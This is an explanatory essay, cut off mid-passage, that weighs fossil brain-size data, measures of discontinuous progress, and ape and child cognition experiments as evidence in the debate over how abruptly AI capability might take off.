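# Was the Rise of Humans Sudden? Brain Size, Cognition, Population and Ecological Impact as Evidence About AI Takeoff

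## The argument from human origins and what counts as a discontinuity

The argument from human origins is an analogy used in debates about how fast artificial intelligence will advance. Humans and chimpanzees share an ancestor that lived roughly six million years ago, a short span in the history of life, and their bodies and brains still have much in common. Yet humans build aircraft, farm much of the planet's land, and largely determine whether chimpanzees survive in the wild. Proponents reason that if such a small biological change produced so much power, a modest improvement in AI might also produce an enormous gain in power, and do so quickly.

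The debate is about takeoff, the period in which AI goes from modest to overwhelming capability or effect. Most accounts of takeoff involve a feedback loop, in which AI helps to build better AI. *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, starts from an early coding assistant that does perhaps 1% of the work of creating the next system. Later systems might do 5% or 50%, and one that can do anything a human can could take over all of it. As the loop gradually strengthens, progress accelerates instead of continuing at a constant rate.

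Eliezer Yudkowsky expects an abrupt AI takeoff, while the economist Robin Hanson and the AI researcher Paul Christiano have argued for a more gradual one. In *Takeoff speeds*, Christiano (2018) contrasted a breakthrough within a small group with a continuous acceleration. His gradual takeoff would still be fast. According to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Christiano expects world output to double over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. At 3% annual growth, a doubling takes about 23 years.

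### The argument in its simplest form

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares give a plain recent version of the argument in *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, a page of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They write that human and chimpanzee brains have the same main parts, and that no extra "engineering" module explains why humans reached the Moon. The wiring differs somewhat, and humans have a more developed prefrontal cortex, but in gross anatomy the main difference is that the human brain is three or four times larger. Ancestral brains grew a little at a time, yet a giant gap in ability opened. Yudkowsky and Soares infer at least one threshold effect, in which a small change in a cause produces a large change in outcome once the cause passes a critical value. They do not know whether the threshold involved communication, abstract concepts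 or a mixture of many things, and they conclude that nobody can tell how close AI is to a similar one.

This version of the argument grants that brains grew gradually but holds that what they could do changed suddenly. Richard Ngo, in *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, states the argument this way: only a few million years after splitting from chimpanzees, humans became much more capable, and did so very fast compared with earlier progress. AI Impacts, a research group that studies past technology for clues about AI, words the conclusion more cautiously. In its *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* (2018), the claim is that evolution made discontinuous progress "in returns, if not in intelligence itself". (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do roughly whatever a human mind can.) This concedes that intelligence could have increased gradually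 even if the payoff from it jumped.

The argument starts from the small biological distance and large gap in power between humans and other apes. To reach a conclusion about AI, it also has to assume that individual intelligence explains the gap and that AI development resembles evolution in the relevant way. AI Impacts doubts both assumptions. Human success may owe more to groups sharing innovations through language than to cleverer individuals. Evolution also does not seem to have been selecting for the things humans turned out to excel at, an objection Christiano develops in his changing selection pressures argument. Either objection weakens the inference to AI without casting doubt on the gap in power itself.

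### Four measures and a timeline

"Power" and "capability" are too loose to plot on a graph. Four quantities can stand in for them:

- Brain size comes from fossils, through cranial capacity, the volume inside the braincase.
- Cognitive ability leaves no fossils, so researchers infer it from experiments on living apes and children, and from the tools that extinct hominins left behind. (Hominins are the members of the human lineage after its split from the chimpanzee lineage.)
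- Population is the number of people alive, which researchers estimate from genes and archaeological remains for the long stretch before censuses.
- Ecological impact is what people do to the rest of the living world, such as the species they wipe out, the land they occupy and the energy they use.

According to a common summary, brain size rose gradually, population and ecological impact rose abruptly, and the pace of cognitive change is uncertain. Whether this is right depends partly on when these changes happened.

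Yoo, Rhie and colleagues (2025), in *Complete sequencing of ape genomes*, estimate that the human and chimpanzee lineages split 5.5 to 6.3 million years ago. *Dart and the Taung juvenile*, a review of the African fossil record, gives a wider range of 6 to 10 million years ago. Fossil evidence favours the older dates. *Sahelanthropus tchadensis* lived about 7 million years ago, and Williams, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Earliest evidence of hominin bipedalism in Sahelanthropus tchadensis*, argue from its limb bones that it walked upright as hominins do. If they are right, the lineages had already split by then.

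*New discoveries of Australopithecus and Homo from Ledi-Geraru, Ethiopia* (Villmoare, Delezene and colleagues, 2026) describes fossils that place the genus *Homo* in Ethiopia 2.78 million years ago, when the older genus *Australopithecus* was still living in the region. *Early hominins from Morocco basal to the Homo sapiens lineage* (Hublin, Lefèvre and colleagues, 2026) accepts that *Homo sapiens* was present in Africa more than 300,000 years ago. *Pan-African model explains Homo sapiens genetic and morphological evolution* makes a more cautious claim, that fossils arguably resembling our species first appear between 300,000 and 243,000 years ago.

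Farming has no single starting date either. *Let's go fishing*, a study of how small-scale societies get their food, places the earliest visibly domesticated cereals at 12,000 to 11,000 years ago. People gathered, and perhaps cultivated, wild cereals before that, and they domesticated plants or animals independently in at least eleven regions. Industrialization began in Britain about 250 years ago.

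The table takes six million years as a round figure for the split and lays the whole period along a line one metre long.

| Event | Years ago | Share of the time since the split | Distance from the end of the line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Split from chimpanzees | 6,000,000 | 100% | 1 m |
| First *Homo* | 2,780,000 | 46% | 46 cm |
| *Homo sapiens* | 300,000 | 5% | 5 cm |
| Farming | 12,000 | 0.2% | 2 mm |
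| Industry | 250 | 0.004% | 0.04 mm |

On a graph at this scale, the industrial era is thinner than most human hairs, so anything that grew with industry looks vertical, even if it grew smoothly from decade to decade.

### Measuring a discontinuity in years

An impression of abruptness is therefore of little use without a way to measure it. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) defines a discontinuity as a jump in a measure far above what its past trend predicted, and expresses its size as the number of years of progress at the earlier rate that happened at once.

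AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* works through an example. A measure stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by two units a year. A new invention takes it to 800. The gain of 200 units equals 100 years of progress at the old rate. Five years have passed in the meantime, so the discontinuity is 95 years. As a formula:

size = (new value − last value) ÷ past yearly gain − years elapsed

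If the past trend was exponential, the same calculation uses doublings instead of units. AI Impacts calls a discontinuity moderate at 10 years or more, large at 100 or more, and "robust" if a researcher judges that the new point clearly departs from an established trend. The method needs at least two earlier data points to establish a trend. Because it subtracts the elapsed years, a century without progress followed by a sudden jump of a century's expected progress scores zero.

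Whether a change counts as a discontinuity also depends on which curve the researcher extends. The steamship Great Eastern of 1858 was about 400 years ahead of its time if ship sizes are projected exponentially from Royal Navy warships. But the warship record also fits hyperbolic growth, in which the percentage growth rate rises as the quantity gets larger. Against that curve, AI Impacts finds, the same ship was only 11 or 13 years early. The choice of curve matters for human history too, because *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress* observes that world output over the past 10,000 years also fits a hyperbolic pattern. A researcher who extends an exponential may therefore find a discontinuity in the industrial era, where one who extends a hyperbola finds that the trend continued.

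Across 38 technological trends, AI Impacts found ten events that produced robust discontinuities of more than a century of progress at the previous rate. One was nuclear weapons, which advanced explosive energy per unit of weight by about 7,000 years of progress. The group had picked trends that looked likely to contain discontinuities, so its count gives a loose upper bound on how common they are. AI Impacts judged the base rate to be low and found no compelling reason to think a discontinuity was more likely for AI than that rate suggests, though it called the question open.

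The count leaves out measures that start from zero. On the first day of production, the number of Xootr scooters in the world went from zero to one. The formula divides the size of a jump by the past rate of progress, which was zero, so this jump counts as infinitely many years of progress. The same thing happens once to every measure that starts at zero, so it doesn't show whether scooters were important. The exclusion matters for the comparison with chimpanzees because many of the vivid contrasts between humans and other apes are also jumps from zero, such as moon landings, written words and fields of wheat.

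As a remedy, AI Impacts suggests that if a new thing matters, some broader measure that people could already track should jump with it. For wheat, that measure might be the number of people a square kilometre can feed, which was above zero long before anyone farmed. Brain size and population are clearly suitable measures, because every hominin species had some of each. Cognitive ability is harder to measure this way. A test that only humans can pass gives every other ape a score of zero, so the choice of test creates a discontinuity.

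### Jumps, new growth rates and acceleration

People use "sudden" for at least three patterns. The first is a jump in level, where a quantity rises sharply between one observation and the next, as explosive power did in 1945. The second is a jump in growth rate, where the quantity starts growing faster but need not jump itself. The printing press seems to have had this effect on books. AI Impacts reports that the doubling time of European book production fell from 104 years to 43 shortly after the press was invented. The third is a jump in both. A superconductor discovered in 1987 was 140 years ahead of the trend in maximum working temperature, and the trend then went from 0.41 to 5.7 kelvin a year.

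In smooth acceleration, each doubling takes a little less time than the one before, so the curve becomes very steep without a break at any point. AI that improves AI would accelerate this way. AI Impacts notes that such a loop is not strictly a discontinuity, because each step is only slightly faster than the last, but that it would feel much like one if growth became fast enough soon enough. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress* therefore distinguishes a discontinuous takeoff from a fast but continuous one.

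A continuous takeoff would give people more warning and more time to prepare safeguards than a discontinuous one, according to the textbook of CeSIA, a French AI safety centre. But they would benefit only if they were tracking the right measure and knew whether to expect linear, exponential or hyperbolic growth.

### Doubling times, axes and windows

Brain volume, head counts and energy use come in different units, so their growth cannot be compared directly. Doubling times can. To find one, divide the later value by the earlier value and work out how many doublings that ratio contains:

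doubling time = years elapsed × ln 2 ÷ ln (later value ÷ earlier value)

A quantity that grows by half in 1,000 years has a doubling time of about 1,710 years (1,000 × 0.693 ÷ 0.405). Here is an invented series with easier numbers.

| Year | Quantity | Doubling time since the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | – |
| 1,000 | 2,000 | 1,000 years |
| 2,000 | 4,000 | 1,000 years |
| 3,000 | 8,000 | 1,000 years |
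| 3,100 | 16,000 | 100 years |
| 3,200 | 32,000 | 100 years |
| 3,300 | 64,000 | 100 years |
| 3,400 | 128,000 | 100 years |

On a linear axis, the first 3,000 years stay within the bottom 6% of the graph and the final century fills the top half. A reader would probably date the great change to about year 3,300, although the growth rate did not change then. On a logarithmic axis, equal distances stand for equal ratios, so a constant doubling time appears as a straight line. The series becomes two straight lines that meet at year 3,000, the second ten times as steep as the first.

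The graph's appearance also depends on which years it covers. If it ends at year 3,000, the linear version still seems to shoot up near its right-hand edge, even though growth was steady up to that point. If it starts at year 3,000, the corner disappears. The first and last values alone give an average doubling time of 486 years, but the quantity never grew at that pace. Steady doubling is enough to surprise people. Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate this with bacteria that double every hour, whose colony stays invisible for a day or two and then covers the dish within hours.

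Gaps in the record can make a change in growth rate look like a huge jump in level. AI Impacts' formula gives the value at year 3,100 a discontinuity of 900 years, because one doubling, equal to 1,000 years of progress at the old rate, took 100 years. If someone had measured the same curve in year 3,010, they would have found a tenth of a doubling, or 100 years of progress in 10, for a discontinuity of 90 years. The underlying growth is identical. This matters for early humans because the evidence is mostly sparse.

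### Sudden on which clock?

Biologists can call a change sudden even if it took longer than all of recorded history. In discussing how easily chimpanzees might have evolved culture, Ngo gives 100,000 years as an example of "a relatively short period" of selection. That is less than 2% of the time since the human and chimpanzee lineages split, but it is also about 4,000 generations and more than eight times as long as people have farmed.

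Dating methods are often too coarse to show how quickly a change happened. At the Moroccan cave that Hublin and colleagues studied, the magnetic record in the sediments gives an age of about 773,000 years, while a technique that estimates when sand grains were last exposed to light gives around 400,000. They have good reasons to prefer the older figure. But when two methods can differ by more than 300,000 years at one site, a change that took 50,000 years may look the same as one that took 500.

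AI forecasts are argued in months and years, so a figure in years from the fossil record does not carry over to them, but a ratio of speeds might. If the common ancestor had a brain about the size of a chimpanzee's, then brain size grew three- or fourfold over six million years, with an average doubling time of 3 to 3.8 million years. Yudkowsky and Soares cite an unofficial estimate that OpenAI's language models grew about a thousandfold in the four years from GPT-2 to GPT-4, which is a doubling about every five months. At that pace, growth from a chimpanzee-sized brain to a human-sized one would take eight to ten months, if model size is the right thing to compare with brain size.

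## Fossil skulls: how brain size changed

Brain size has the longest direct record of the four measures. Brains rot, so researchers measure the braincases that sometimes survive. They can fill a whole skull with seeds or beads and measure how much it holds, which is its cranial capacity. More often they work from an endocast, a cast of the inside of the braincase. Sediment occasionally forms one naturally, and a CT scan can produce a digital one without touching the bone.

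Cranial capacity is 5 to 10% larger than the brain because the braincase also contains spaces with no brain tissue, as Dunbar (2026) notes in *Evolutionary lags in the primate brain size/body size relationship revisited*. This error is small compared with the threefold increase in brain size. Dating is a bigger problem. Researchers usually date the layers around a fossil rather than the bone itself, and Gingerich (2022), in *Pattern and rate in the Plio-Pleistocene evolution of modern human brain size*, puts the typical standard error at 5 to 8% of a fossil's age. For a skull 1.5 million years old, that is roughly 100,000 years either way.

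Researchers also have to choose between plotting absolute and relative brain size. Large animals tend to have large brains, so a species can gain brain volume just by growing bigger. Relative brain size allows for this, but calculating it requires a body mass, which researchers estimate from leg bones, hips or other surviving bones. Most fossil skulls are found without any of these, so some researchers plot absolute volume, which involves less guesswork. Part of the disagreement about the shape of the curve comes from researchers using different measures.

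### Growth within species

*Hominin brain size increase has emerged from within-species encephalization* (Püschel, Nicholson and colleagues, 2024) is the most detailed study of relative brain size. It uses 285 cranial capacities and 431 body masses, covering about seven million years up to the end of the last ice age. It examines whether brains grew gradually within each species, or whether species stayed much the same while new ones appeared with bigger brains. Either process would raise the average over time, so a plot of all the skulls together cannot distinguish them.

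Of the 285 skulls, 184 had no body mass estimate of their own, so Püschel and colleagues drew one at random from the range known for the species. They also drew each skull's age at random from its dating range, and its species at random where experts disagree about it. They did this 1,000 times and combined the resulting datasets with 1,000 possible hominin family trees. They accepted an effect as significant only if it passed the usual 5% test in at least 95% of the runs.

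To separate the two kinds of growth, they split each skull's date into two numbers: the average date of its species, and the skull's own distance from that average. A skull 1.3 million years old, from a species that averages 1.5 million, counts as 200,000 years late for its species. They did the same with body mass. In outline, the model is:

log(cranial capacity) = a + b₁ × (species' average date) + b₂ × (skull's distance from that date) + b₃ × (species' average body mass) + b₄ × (individual's distance from that mass) + shared ancestry

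Each species can have its own b₂. Two effects were significant. Later skulls within a species had larger capacities (b₂), and species with heavier bodies had larger brains (b₃). Once the model allowed for these effects and for shared ancestry, a species' average date had no significant effect on brain size.

Relative brain size rose within species, while body mass accounts for the differences in brain size between species. Later species still tended to have larger brains. A new species with a bigger body had a bigger brain to match, and its relative brain size kept growing from the level its ancestors had reached.

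The rise also got faster. Slopes were shallow in early species such as *Australopithecus africanus* and steeper in later ones such as *Homo heidelbergensis* and *Homo sapiens*. The correlation between a species' slope and its place in time was 0.74, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relationship. Neanderthals had the steepest slope, and without them the correlation was 0.9. These correlations measure how consistently the slopes steepened, not by how much. Püschel and colleagues describe the pattern as gradual but accelerating.

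The result held when they merged similar species, dropped doubtful skulls or filled in the missing body masses by another method. Random body masses make it hard to detect a link between brain and body size within a species, so failing to find one is only weak evidence that it doesn't exist. Living humans, baboons and macaques also show only a weak link, however. The result also depends on separating the two levels, because an analysis that mixed them gave the opposite trend. *Quantitative uniqueness of human brain evolution revealed through phylogenetic comparative analysis* reaches a similar conclusion with a method that predicts each hominin's brain size without using any hominin data, then tracks how far the real brain exceeds the prediction. In the best-fitting model, that excess grew at an accelerating rate, though a model with acceleration and no consistent direction fitted almost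 as well.

### New species and extinctions

Du, Zipkin and colleagues (2018), in *Pattern and process in hominin brain size evolution are scale-dependent*, used absolute brain volume instead. They grouped 94 fossils from 3.2 million to 500,000 years ago into 200,000-year intervals and fitted six models to the interval averages. The models included a steady rise, random drift, no change, and combinations that switched once from no change to another pattern. The steady rise fitted best by a wide margin.

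Du and colleagues then asked what had raised average brain size. It could have risen through growth within lineages, the appearance of larger-brained species or the disappearance of smaller-brained ones. In George Washington University's *Brain size of human ancestors evolved gradually over 3 million years* (2018), Du compares these to a football coach making a team heavier by sending the players to the gym, recruiting bigger ones or cutting the smallest. Du and colleagues attributed 88% of the increase to growth within lineages when they recognized few species, and 64% when they recognized many.

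Those percentages differ largely because of how researchers name species. If a researcher divides one slowly changing population into an earlier and a later species, the brain growth between them no longer counts as growth within a lineage. Under either classification, the arrival and extinction of species mattered at particular times. The appearance of *Homo* raised the average hominin brain size around two million years ago. The extinction of small-brained species also raised the average, without requiring any brain to get bigger. These species included *Paranthropus*, a heavy-jawed side branch whose last eastern African members disappeared about 1.4 million years ago.

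Both teams therefore attribute most of the growth to change within lineages, but the 64% and 88% are not shares of the trend that Püschel and colleagues found, because Du and colleagues measured absolute brain volume rather than relative size. Du and colleagues also stopped at 500,000 years ago, which leaves out *Homo sapiens* and most of the period in which Püschel and colleagues found the fastest growth.

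A gradual trend in the fossils can hide sudden changes on a finer scale. Du and colleagues used measurements from living species to calculate that constant selection of typical strength would enlarge brains by a factor of 1.2 every 300,000 years. Actual growth within lineages was slower than that in every interval except 1.7 to 1.4 million years ago. They infer that brains grew in bursts separated by pauses or drift, each too brief to show up in the fossil record.

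### The case for steps

Stephen Jay Gould and Niles Eldredge argued that species mostly stay the same and change in short bursts when they branch, a pattern they named punctuated equilibrium. They applied this idea to the human brain. According to *Through Time and Across Traits*, they saw no gradual brain growth within any hominin species and attributed the overall increase in brain size to some unchanging species succeeding more than others.

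If brains grew mainly when species branched, a species with more branching points in its ancestry should have a larger brain for its body. Püschel and colleagues tested this prediction and found no significant effect, but they still found growth within species. This is good evidence against the strict version, at least for relative brain size.

A mix of sudden and gradual growth fits the evidence better. Shultz, Nelson and Dunbar (2012), in *Hominin cognitive evolution*, found step increases in brain size about 1.8 million, one million and 100,000 years ago, along with gradual growth within *Homo erectus* and *Homo sapiens*. Brain size in *Homo* rose gradually in Africa, but in Eurasia it jumped about 400,000 and 100,000 years ago, when new groups migrated there. These migrants may plausibly have brought larger brains that had evolved gradually elsewhere, in which case the Eurasian record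 would show a jump even though no population's brain size had increased suddenly.

Gingerich shows how much the choice of time scale matters. He combined 14 earlier studies into one series of 233 skulls from the broad lineage leading to modern humans, then analysed it using time bins of different widths. In the table, "random" means change with no consistent direction.

| Width of time bins | Pattern, from oldest to most recent |
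|---|---|
| No bins | Mostly stasis |
| 50,000 years | Stasis, random, stasis, random |
| 100,000 years | Stasis, growth, stasis, growth |
| 200,000 years | Random, growth, random, growth |
| One line through everything | Steady growth |

Gingerich prefers a time scale of 100,000 years because it matches the precision of the dates. On that scale, brains barely changed from 3.2 to 2 million years ago, grew until 1.5 million, stayed roughly level until 700,000, and then grew again until about 10,000 years ago. The boundaries between these phases vary with the stretch of the series he tested. The last growth phase could begin as early as 1.1 million years ago, and the plateau before it could last until 400,000 years ago.

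This contradicts the finding of a steady rise less than it seems to. Du and colleagues allowed for only one change of pattern, so they did not test a pattern of two plateaus and two growth phases. Their data also ended early in the second growth phase. Of the steps that Shultz and colleagues reported, those at 1.8 million and 100,000 years ago fall in growth phases, but the one at one million years ago falls in the middle of a plateau.

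Larger bodies explain some of the brain growth around two million years ago. Gardner, Püschel and colleagues (2026), in *Competing models of hominin body size evolution*, analysed 386 specimens and found a marked increase in body mass in later *Homo*. University of Reading's *Bigger bodies were a late addition for humans* (2026) dates the increase to between 2.5 and 2 million years ago, with averages of about 40 kilograms in *Australopithecus* and 60 or more in *Homo erectus*. Even if brains grew in proportion to bodies, that would enlarge them by only half, so a threefold increase in brain volume would still mean that brains doubled in size relative to bodies.

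Dunbar sees a sharper break. On his plot, australopithecines have about the brain size expected of primates their size, and relative brain size starts rising steeply with *Homo* about 2.5 million years ago. He calls this an explosive increase without a corresponding change in body size, which is hard to reconcile with the findings of Gardner and colleagues. He used one point per species, so his plot cannot show whether the growth happened within species or between them.

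Recent work also questions what caused the growth. Hubbe and Harvati (2026), in *Evolutionary drivers of encephalization and facial reduction in the genus Homo*, tested six evolutionary models on the outer shape and size of *Homo* braincases. For the main change in shape on the line to modern humans, random drift received 96% of the statistical support and steady directional selection under 4%. For overall size, stasis did best, even though braincases got larger from early *Homo* to *Homo heidelbergensis*. The method penalizes complicated models, and with only six groups of skulls on that line, directional selection's better fit did not outweigh the penalty for its extra complexity. Hubbe and Harvati acknowledge that they may have had too few groups to test punctuated equilibrium properly. In contrast, *Accelerated evolution increased craniofacial divergence between humans and great apes*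 reports that human skulls accumulated about twice as much change in shape as a neutral model predicts, which is evidence against drift. The dispute is mainly about why brains grew, and it does little to change the evidence on how fast they grew.

### How long brains took to double

*Variation and convergence in the morpho-functional properties of the mammalian neocortex* gives a cranial capacity of about 450 cubic centimetres for *Australopithecus* three million years ago, and 1,350 to 1,500 for modern humans and Neanderthals. Using the lower modern figure:

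doubling time = 3,000,000 × 0.693 ÷ ln(1,350 ÷ 450) ≈ 1.9 million years

Gingerich's regression line gives almost the same doubling time, about 1.7 million years. The doubling time since the split from chimpanzees is longer, 3 to 3.8 million years, because that average includes the early period, when brains grew little.

Growth in steps would shorten these times, but brain growth would still be slow in human terms. If brains tripled entirely within Gingerich's two growth phases, which lasted about 1.2 million years in total, the doubling time would be about 760,000 years, or 30,000 generations. Even at that pace, average brain volume would take roughly 110,000 years to increase by about 124 cubic centimetres, the standard deviation among people today.

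AI Impacts' threshold for a large discontinuity, a century of progress at the earlier rate, is too small to use here. At the average rate, a century of progress for a brain of 1,350 cubic centimetres is about 0.05 cubic centimetres, far too little to detect in a fossil. To stand out from the dating errors, a discontinuity would have to equal at least 100,000 years of earlier growth.

Brains may have been able to change faster than they did over the long term. Gingerich estimates that average brain size typically moved up or down by 0.15 standard deviations per generation, over a thousand times the long-term rate, but almost all of these changes cancelled out. If every change had been an increase, brains would have tripled in less than 2,000 years. Gingerich extrapolated this estimate from sparse fossils, and some of the variation between them is noise, but field studies of living species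 gave nearly the same typical change per generation.

### Small brains, large brains and the past 100,000 years

Brain growth was common among hominins but not inevitable, so a single rising line also leaves out some species. *Homo floresiensis*, a species about a metre tall from the Indonesian island of Flores, lived between roughly 100,000 and 50,000 years ago and had a brain of around 430 cubic centimetres. *Homo naledi*, from South Africa, had a brain of 465 to 610 cubic centimetres and overlapped in time with Neanderthals. Both species had brain sizes within or close to the range of much earlier hominins. Gingerich left them out of his calculations because he was tracing the lineage that led to modern humans. Püschel and colleagues included them and found that they did not overturn the overall trend.

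Neanderthals make it hard to explain human dominance by brain size. Their brains were about as large as those of modern humans, and Püschel and colleagues found that their brain size increased faster than that of any other species in the study. *Towards correlative archaeology of the human mind* observes that brain enlargement alone cannot be what sets modern humans apart.

The record within *Homo sapiens* is less clear. Püschel and colleagues found rapid growth, but a single slope for a species more than 300,000 years old does not show when the growth took place. Shultz and colleagues found a step increase about 100,000 years ago, but Hubbe and Harvati found that braincases became smaller in later and recent *Homo sapiens*. People today have larger brains relative to their bodies than *Homo sapiens* fossils from about 100,000 years ago, which Dunbar attributes to smaller bodies. These results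 give little support for continued growth in absolute brain size over the past 100,000 years.

Brains may even have shrunk. *Endocranial volumes and human evolution* gives an average of 1,499 cubic centimetres for *Homo sapiens* in the late Palaeolithic, towards the end of the last ice age. That is about 10% above the usual modern figure of 1,350. In 2021 Jeremy DeSilva and colleagues dated a decrease to only about 3,000 years ago. They suggested that people in complex societies needed less brain tissue because they could rely on knowledge held by others. Brian Villmoare and Mark Grabowski disputed this in 2022, arguing that the dataset had too few skulls from the critical period and that human brain size had not changed noticeably in 30,000 years.

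A simulation in *Why did the human brain size evolve?* produces a decrease of only about 20 grams, starting about 180,000 years ago, whereas the fossils suggest it started within the past 10,000 years. Researchers still dispute when the decline happened and whether it happened at all, but neither side claims that brains grew while people took up farming and built industries.

### Neurons and organization

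Volume is a crude measure of what a brain contains. The neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel counts neurons instead, and puts the human total at about 86 billion. She finds that across primate species, the number of neurons rises roughly in proportion to brain mass. Fossils have no neurons, so any estimate for an extinct hominin has to start from its cranial capacity. At the modern human density, 450 cubic centimetres would hold about 29 billion neurons, which gives the same threefold increase and doubling time as volume. The growth in neurons would differ from the growth in volume only if density had changed, which can't be determined from an empty skull.

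The arrangement of the brain may have changed more quickly than its size. The brain's folds leave impressions on the inside of the skull, which researchers use to compare the layout of fossil brains with that of ape brains and those of living people. *Human cooperation and evolutionary transitions in individuality* dates the first signs of reorganization in the frontal lobes to about 1.76 million years ago, and a human-like arrangement to about 1.5 million. If those dates are right, *Homo* had existed for about a million years before its frontal lobes began to look human. The change then took about 260,000 years, much less time than brain volume took to double, and would have ended long before brains reached their modern size.

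Such impressions record only the brain's surface, not the wiring underneath. *Homo floresiensis* suggests that volume alone can also be a poor guide to cognitive ability. Its brain was slightly smaller than the 450 cubic centimetres typical of *Australopithecus*, yet *Variation and convergence in the morpho-functional properties of the mammalian neocortex* credits it with sophisticated tools and perhaps the ability to navigate at sea.

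## Experiments with apes and children: how large the cognitive gap is

Skulls show that brains tripled in size, but not how cognitive abilities changed. To measure the cognitive gap between humans and other apes, psychologists give living apes and people the same problems and compare their results.

Such comparisons can roughly place an ability on the family tree. If humans and great apes share an ability that monkeys lack, their common ancestor probably had it. If only humans have it, it probably evolved after the split from chimpanzees about six million years ago, but the comparisons cannot show when after the split it appeared or how quickly. They also use chimpanzees as stand-ins for an ancestor that nobody can test, although chimpanzees have been evolving since the split for just as long as humans have.

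Failures are harder to interpret than successes. An ape may fail because it lacks the ability, doesn't want the reward or has never seen anything like the apparatus. *The Evolution of Intelligence* (2013) stresses that great apes' abilities depend heavily on how they grew up, and argues that researchers should look for the highest level that adults reach. It endorses the psychologist David Premack's rule of thumb that great apes normally reach the level of a three-and-a-half-year-old child but go no further. But the equivalent age varies a great deal from task to task.

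### One set of tests for three species

In *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition* (2007), Herrmann, Call and colleagues gave the same 16 tasks to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 German children aged two and a half. The apes lived in sanctuaries and care centres in Africa and Indonesia, and the chimpanzees were ten years old on average. In most tasks, an experimenter sat across a table from the participant, who often had to point to where a reward was hidden.

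Half of the test covered space, quantities and causality in the physical world. The other half covered social learning, communication and theory of mind, which means working out what others see, want or intend. Herrmann and colleagues wanted to choose between two explanations of human cognition. If humans simply have more general intelligence, children should lead by a similar margin in both halves. The researchers' cultural intelligence hypothesis is that humans evolved special skills for learning from other people. If that is right, children this young should lead only in the social half.

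| Share of correct responses | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Physical tasks** | 68% | 68% | 59% |
| Space | 71% | 71% | 60% |
| Quantities | 67% | 68% | 63% |
| Causality | 65% | 66% | 55% |
| **Social tasks** | 74% | 36% | 33% |
| Social learning | 86% | 10% | 7% |
| Communication | 72% | 57% | 55% |
| Theory of mind | 65% | 40% | 36% |

The results fit the cultural hypothesis well, but the averages hide large differences between individual tasks. In the physical half of the tests, 74% of chimpanzees used a stick to reach a reward, compared with 23% of children. Children were better at inferring where a reward was from the noise it made, with 85% correct against 61% for chimpanzees. Herrmann and colleagues acknowledge that this could also mean humans are unusually good at reasoning about hidden causes in general, and that other people's intentions may be just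 one kind of hidden cause.

The social average depends heavily on social learning, which had only three trials. In each, the participant watched someone solve a problem with no obvious solution and then tried it. Without social learning, the children's lead over chimpanzees falls from 38 percentage points to 20.

Guessing also distorts the comparison. Participants could succeed by chance in 90% of the physical tasks but only 33% of the social ones. In a task with two choices, someone who knows the answer 40% of the time and otherwise guesses will score 70% on average. Someone who knows it 60% of the time will score 80%, so guessing halves the difference between them. Guessing would therefore shrink differences mainly in the physical tasks, but it does not explain why chimpanzees beat the children at some of them.

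A human ran every test, which might have favoured the children. Herrmann and colleagues reply that earlier studies with the same social tasks found no sign that apes did better with a partner of their own species. The children were also shyer than the apes around new people and objects, so shyness is less likely to have lowered the apes' scores. But the children had been talking for about a year, and had spent their lives among people who point things out and show them how things work.

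### A puzzle box with three stages

If the human advantage lies in learning from others, it should matter most when people build on each other's solutions. Over generations, this can build up knowledge and skills beyond what one individual could invent, which is called cumulative culture. In *Identification of the Social and Cognitive Processes Underlying Human Cumulative Culture* (2012), Dean, Kendal and colleagues used a puzzle box to look for what makes cumulative culture possible.

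The box had three stages, each building on the one before. Sliding a door released a small reward. Pressing a button let the door slide further and released a better one, and turning a dial gave access to the best. Chimpanzees and capuchin monkeys received carrot, then apple, then grapes. Children aged three and four received increasingly attractive stickers. All worked in groups, so each could watch and copy a successful neighbour.

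After 30 hours with the box, one of 33 chimpanzees had reached the third stage and four more had reached the second. In additional groups, a trained chimpanzee demonstrated all three stages, but this did not help the others much. No capuchin reached the third stage in 53 hours. Of the 35 children, 15 reached it within two and a half hours.

The children also helped each other. Dean and colleagues counted 23 clear cases of teaching, such as telling another child which button to push, and 215 cases of children giving away a sticker. They saw no teaching or voluntary sharing among the chimpanzees or capuchins. Children who were taught more and given more got further, as did those who copied more. Every child who reached the third stage had at least one of these forms of social support. Dean and colleagues concluded that teaching, imitation and generosity together make cumulative culture possible.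 They found no support for rival explanations, such as dominant animals hogging the box or others stealing the rewards.

But they had not tested children on their own. Reindl, Gwilliams and colleagues (2020), in *Skills and motivations underlying children’s cumulative cultural learning*, gave the same box to 35 children one at a time, for up to 20 minutes each. Nine reached the third stage without help, compared with 15 in the original groups, but the difference was not statistically significant. Being in a group seemed to matter more for getting started, since 19 of the solitary children never solved the first stage, compared with eight in the groups.

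About a quarter of children solved the box by themselves in 20 minutes, which undermines the claim that children need social support to solve it. Since 3% of chimpanzees solved it in 30 hours, it is also harder to attribute the gap between children and chimpanzees to social learning alone. The comparison is still uneven, because an experimenter had told the solitary children that they could win three kinds of sticker, and the children had probably seen many more buttons and dials than the chimpanzees had.

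### Whether other animals have cumulative culture

Reindl and colleagues trace much of the disagreement about animal culture to two definitions of cumulative culture. Under a process-focused definition, a tradition is cumulative if it gradually becomes more efficient or complex as individuals learn it from each other. Japanese macaques may qualify, because their methods of washing food improved over 60 years. A product-focused definition also requires a result that no individual could invent from scratch, such as a bow and arrow. The puzzle box meets the first definition but not the second, because some children can solve it alone.

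Some researchers think that apes cannot copy know-how at all. On this view, each ape reinvents a skill that was already within its reach, and other apes at most draw its attention to the right place or materials. In *Chimpanzees use social information to acquire a skill they fail to innovate*, van Leeuwen, DeTroy and colleagues (2024) tested this with 66 chimpanzees at a Zambian sanctuary. To get food from the apparatus, a chimpanzee had to fetch a wooden ball, pull out a drawer and hold it open, put the ball in and push the drawer shut.

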